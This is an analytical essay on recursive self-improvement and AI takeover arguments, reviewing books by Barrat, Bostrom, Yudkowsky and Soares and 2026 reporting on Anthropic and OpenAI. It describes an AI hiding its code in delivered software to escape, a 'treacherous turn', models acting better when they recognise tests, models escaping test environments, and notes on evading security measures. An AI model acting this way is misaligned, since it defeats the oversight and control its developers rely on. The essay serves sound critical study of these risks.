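Barrat is more convincing about containment. In one escape plan he describes, the system hides a copy of its code inside software that it gives its makers. Any container has this weakness if people use what comes out of it. Barrat warns readers not to imagine machines as people, but also asks them to imagine waking up in a prison guarded by mice. The comparison makes the escape vivid, but it implies that a machine would share a prisoner's wish for freedom, which would be true only if freedom served its goals.

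Not all the chapter's numbers are reliable. Barrat writes that tiny self-copying machines whose number doubles every minute and a half would total 68 billion after ten hours. Doubling that fast would produce more machines than there are atoms in the observable universe. A total of 68 billion fits a doubling time of about 17 minutes.

The publisher of Barrat's *Our Final Invention* quotes The New Yorker as finding "a strong case for why we should be at least a little worried". An acquaintance of Barrat's, reviewing the book on Scientific American's former blog network, praised its explanations but counted only about half a chapter on what anyone could do. The reviewer also noted that most AI researchers dismissed the idea of an AI takeover. Another reviewer, Peter (2014), thought Barrat wasn't curious enough about why they disagreed. Berke, in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, made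 the point most useful to engineers, that people can see how difficult it is to build security into digital tools without imagining a doomsday.

### Bostrom on speed, power and deception

Barrat's curve has a fixed rate of growth. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom let the rate vary. He defined it as the effort and skill that go into improving a system, divided by the system's "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve further. If a system gets better at research but the remaining improvements get harder at the same rate, progress stays steady. This approach is more careful than assuming an explosion, but it doesn't give values for either quantity.

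*Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's notes on one chapter of Nick Bostrom's book, includes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom attributes human dominance over other animals to a slight advantage in mental abilities, but Davis argues that a large gain in intelligence needn't bring an equally large gain in power. The objection is partly right about security, because the damage a system can do depends on the access people give it. Anthropic, for example, increased the damage Claude could do by widening its permissions. But a more capable system may also find access that nobody meant to give it, as OpenAI's models did when they escaped their test environment.

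Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and misbehaves once people can no longer stop it. No experiment has shown a model carrying out such a long plan, but some models do behave better in situations they identify as tests, which is part of the mechanism Bostrom described.

### From limited confidence to near-certain escape

In 2012, Roman Yampolskiy helped call for a new field of AI safety engineering. In the Nautilus magazine article *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, he and Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, wrote that the control problem has no solution once AI can improve itself (Hunt and Yampolskiy, 2023).

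Hunt and Yampolskiy argue that people could control a superintelligence only if they could explain its choices, predict them, and verify the explanations and predictions. Nobody can fully do this with today's models. The two add that predicting a smarter system's actions would require people to match its intelligence.

People can sometimes limit a system's behaviour without predicting it, as with a DNA synthesiser that makes only sequences on an approved list. Such limits can have flaws, and they are hard to write for a general system, but the argument in Nautilus doesn't rule them out.

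The conclusion also gets stronger as the essay goes on. Hunt and Yampolskiy first observe that people can have only "probabilistic confidence" in explanations and predictions of what AI will do, which they call unacceptable when the stakes are so high. Later they write that general AI is "all but certain" to escape human control before long, and they compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette with a live round in almost every chamber. In a six-chamber revolver, five rounds would mean an 83% chance of death, compared with 17% for one round. They give no estimate that would justify the higher figure.

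Their case for caution doesn't depend on that figure. The essay also calls for companies to show that their products are safe, which is reasonable when a mistake could be irreversible, even if the chance of disaster is small or unknown.

Hunt and Yampolskiy reject the idea of programming an AI system to be benevolent, because it could reprogram itself. Barrat, by contrast, expected a superintelligent system to refuse to let anyone change its goals. Everitt and colleagues' chess agents show that neither view always holds, because the outcome depends on whether an agent judges a change by the goal it has now or the one it would have after the change.

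### One chance to get it right

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's, everyone will die. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) sets out their reasoning. Developers adjust billions of weights until a model's answers improve, without understanding how it produces them. Training therefore shapes behaviour directly but goals only indirectly. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, but people went on to invent sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies none. Similarly, an AI system trained to win people's approval might come to want something that resembles approval only in training. It would pursue this persistently and, being more intelligent than people, would win any conflict with them.

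A review in Lawfare quotes the book's phrase for such systems, "grown, not crafted". The evidence supports this part of the argument, since nobody can read a model's goals from its weights, and training has sometimes taught the wrong goal. One AI, for example, kept collecting keys it had no use for. But the book also makes a much stronger claim, that developers will almost certainly fail. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carried over to quite different situations and some did not, so the outcome for a far more capable system remains open.

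The definition of superintelligence in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quoted in *Book Review*, includes the ability of AI to "reflect on and improve itself". But the book's argument doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. Its online supplement *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* calls a rapid takeoff fairly likely but not necessary to the argument, which assumes only that AI will keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. The supplement also warns that smooth progress can cross a threshold. In a nuclear reaction, a little extra uranium can raise the number of new neutrons each neutron produces from just below one to just above one, and the reaction then runs away.

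In *More Was Possible*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier argues that the book's case depends on fast takeoff, which gets only two sentences in the introduction. The book later relies on the claim that humanity gets one real attempt, but if progress is continuous, developers can learn from earlier systems and have more than one chance.

*A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the argument, from the book's supplement, that developers must align an AI system before it is powerful enough to kill them, and that the alignment must still hold afterwards, under new conditions. It accepts that a system expecting stronger rivals later might attempt a takeover with only a 10% chance of success, and so warn people. But it argues that conditions would still be new once a system could confidently take over.

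Collier seems right that gradual progress gives developers more evidence, which weakens the claim that failure is certain, but Yudkowsky and Soares are right that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem. At some point people have to trust a system in a situation they couldn't safely test, and the earlier evidence is less useful if the model can recognise tests.

Adler, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how the book uses space probes and nuclear reactors to show how often engineers fail at ambitious projects. Akman had offered space engineering as a model, while admitting that many launches fail. Both uses are fair. Space agencies were able to learn from their failures because they could build another probe after losing one.

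Reviewers disagreed about the book. Transformer's *Book Review* argued that it should be a wake-up call but called it a chore to read. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* for The Guardian, Shariatmadari (2025) recalled that Yudkowsky had once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, but added that a serial doom-monger can still be right. The failed forecast is a reason to trust Yudkowsky's confidence less, but it doesn't show which step of the book's argument is wrong.

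### "Could" becomes "will"

The books discuss future machines. In June 2026, *When AI builds itself* gave journalists Anthropic's account of its own work. Anthropic defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. It wrote that this had not happened yet and was not inevitable, but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for."

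The essay describes three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the research while people choose its direction, or AI takes over the whole process. Anthropic thought the second was the likely one. It was least certain about alignment in the third, where rare faults might become more common as models built their successors.

Some important caveats are in the footnotes. In one test, Anthropic picked 129 moments when its researchers had taken a detour and asked Claude models to suggest a better next step. Another Claude model judged the suggestions, and the best model's success rate rose from 51% to 64% in five months. According to a footnote, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time in 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong. Claude also made a small training program 52 times faster, compared with four times for a skilled person working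 four to eight hours. According to another footnote, this result doesn't measure how much faster real training would be.

Two news reports left out qualifications that Anthropic had made. *Anthropic proposes a global slowdown of AI development* (Moon, 2026), published by Engadget, reported a warning that AI systems "will soon be able to" build their successors, where Anthropic had written "could". Anthropic also wanted the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development, and expected to use that option only if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Anthropic Calls for Global Pause on AI Development Amid Rising Concern* (2026), published by Tech Times, described this as a call for a pause that the company hoped would start soon.

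Stokel-Walker (2026), in the Scientific American article *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, kept the word "option" and looked at the company's motives, noting that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing days earlier. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the warning was "a genuine call to slow down" and saw no chance that companies would do so. That view was a little too strong, since Anthropic later delayed training, but a delay of several weeks at one company is far from a coordinated pause. A company's financial interest is a good reason to ask for outside evidence, but it doesn't show that the warning is false. Booth (2026), in the TIME feature *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, raised the same problem by asking "Should we believe them?" about the people building AI.

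*What "RSI" means and why some fear it* (Scribner, 2026) is less alarming than its headline. Axios put the word "doomsday" above a picture of a bomb made of circuits, but the article says that "We're not there yet", that self-improvement isn't dangerous by itself, and that critics see mostly automated coding. It also says that unwanted traits can pass between models through training data, but doesn't mention how fragile that effect has been in experiments.

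*Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), published in Der Spiegel, opens with an alarming report that an OpenAI model had left notes on how later versions could get around security measures, though Schlak says nobody knows whether the notes came from the models involved in the company's escape incident. The rest of the article is more balanced. Jeff Clune, who worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine and co-founded a company that has raised more than $650 million to build self-improving AI, gives the technology about a 10% chance of arriving within two years and 50% within five. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, replies that people still choose which code the AI should improve, and that AI is not good enough at judging its own results. Yang calls verification "the real gap" on the way to autonomous systems.

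Yang's point applies to safety as well as speed. If a company fully automated a system's self-improvement before it could verify the changes, the system might keep changing without anyone knowing whether it was getting better.

### What the sceptics get right

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published by Tech Policy Press in November, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. The question is useful because the answers differ so much. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self is a Python program around a frozen model. At Anthropic, it would have to include the model, the training software, the computers and the staff who choose the goals.

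Salvaggio argues that recent gains come largely from training that rewards answers a program can check automatically. This works well for code and mathematics, but it doesn't show that models are improving at everything else AI research requires. METR's estimate of a doubled pace likewise covers well-specified tasks. The argument is only partly reassuring, because breaking into a computer also has a checkable result, while "harmless" has no agreed test. A loop that improves only what machines can check could make a system more capable while its safety stayed the same or got worse.

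Salvaggio also compares a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own speaker. Copies of one model share the same training, so their ideas converge unless something adds variety. Guo and colleagues' agents, which wrote their own tests, often went wrong this way. Loops with outside tests can do better, and the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps some variety by archiving earlier agents.

Salvaggio's best evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents questions from unpublished papers submitted to a leading conference, and the papers' authors graded the agents' work. The agents could build the software for an experiment but were poor at choosing hypotheses and recognising when to start again. This is strong evidence that those agents could not run AI research alone. It is weaker evidence about later agents, because the success rate of OpenAI's agents on shorter research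 tasks doubled between March and October.

*Hyster-AI* (Higgins, 2026), a newsletter article from December, is more dismissive. It calls the fear of AI spiralling out of control unfounded, and uses "doomers" for people whose worry has gone "past the point of rational fear". This defines doomers as irrational, so using the label doesn't show that a particular worry is irrational. Higgins does grant that self-improvement is concerning "on the face of it", because misaligned behaviour might pass into new and more powerful models.

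Part of this scepticism seems reasonable. No AI system has built a complete successor without people, several of the alarming incidents happened because people had misconfigured a test, and human extinction can fairly be called speculative. But the models in those incidents did enter real organisations' systems without permission, so some loss of control has been real.

### Reading too much into the evidence

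One recurring mistake on both sides is to read a theorem about the worst case as a forecast. Moser and colleagues proved that every gate will misjudge some possible change, but such changes might make up one proposal in ten or one in a trillion, so the theorem can't be used to predict whether a particular gate will fail this year. The title of Alfonseca and colleagues' paper, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, makes this mistake easy because it leaves out the theorem's strict definition of containment.

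Another mistake is to treat "cannot be guaranteed" as if it meant "will fail". Ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 26%, but also with a rate of zero. Adler writes that the only safe way to build superintelligence would be to know with 100% certainty that alignment will work the first time. Civil aviation has never met that standard and is still very safe. A superintelligence might justify a stricter standard than an airliner because the harm could be permanent, but failing to meet it would not make disaster certain.

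Sceptics sometimes make the reverse mistake of concluding that self-improvement won't happen because it isn't happening today. Pickering (2026), in *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, rightly separates AI-assisted development, in which people set the goals and check the data, from a system that improves itself. But Pickering also rejects the inference that the first will turn into the second. The way people and AI divide the work today can't settle that question, because companies are handing more of the work to AI. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts the fast takeoff that many AI researchers expect. Even slower self-improvement could make each round of tests out of date.

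The most common confusion is between a program that edits itself and a company that automates its research. The term "recursive self-improvement" makes the two easy to confuse. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press explainer, reports that some AI companies use the term for any feedback from AI on improving a model, while others mean a fully autonomous process. In the same article, the computer scientist John Thickstun says that a kind of recursive self-improvement has gone on for years, because researchers use old models to write code for new ones. He and the physicist Anthony Aguirre could both be right, since Aguirre is talking about the fully autonomous kind when he calls it probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

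An article in Scientific American applies the idea even more loosely, using AlphaGo Zero to make Good's self-improving machine seem less far-fetched. AlphaGo Zero became excellent at Go by playing millions of games against itself. But people wrote its learning program, which it couldn't change, and the rules of Go determined who won each game.

Readers who confuse these cases may expect a company's models to go through several new generations a day, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's code does. They may also assume that company staff approve each new version of every self-editing program, though those human checks may not exist.
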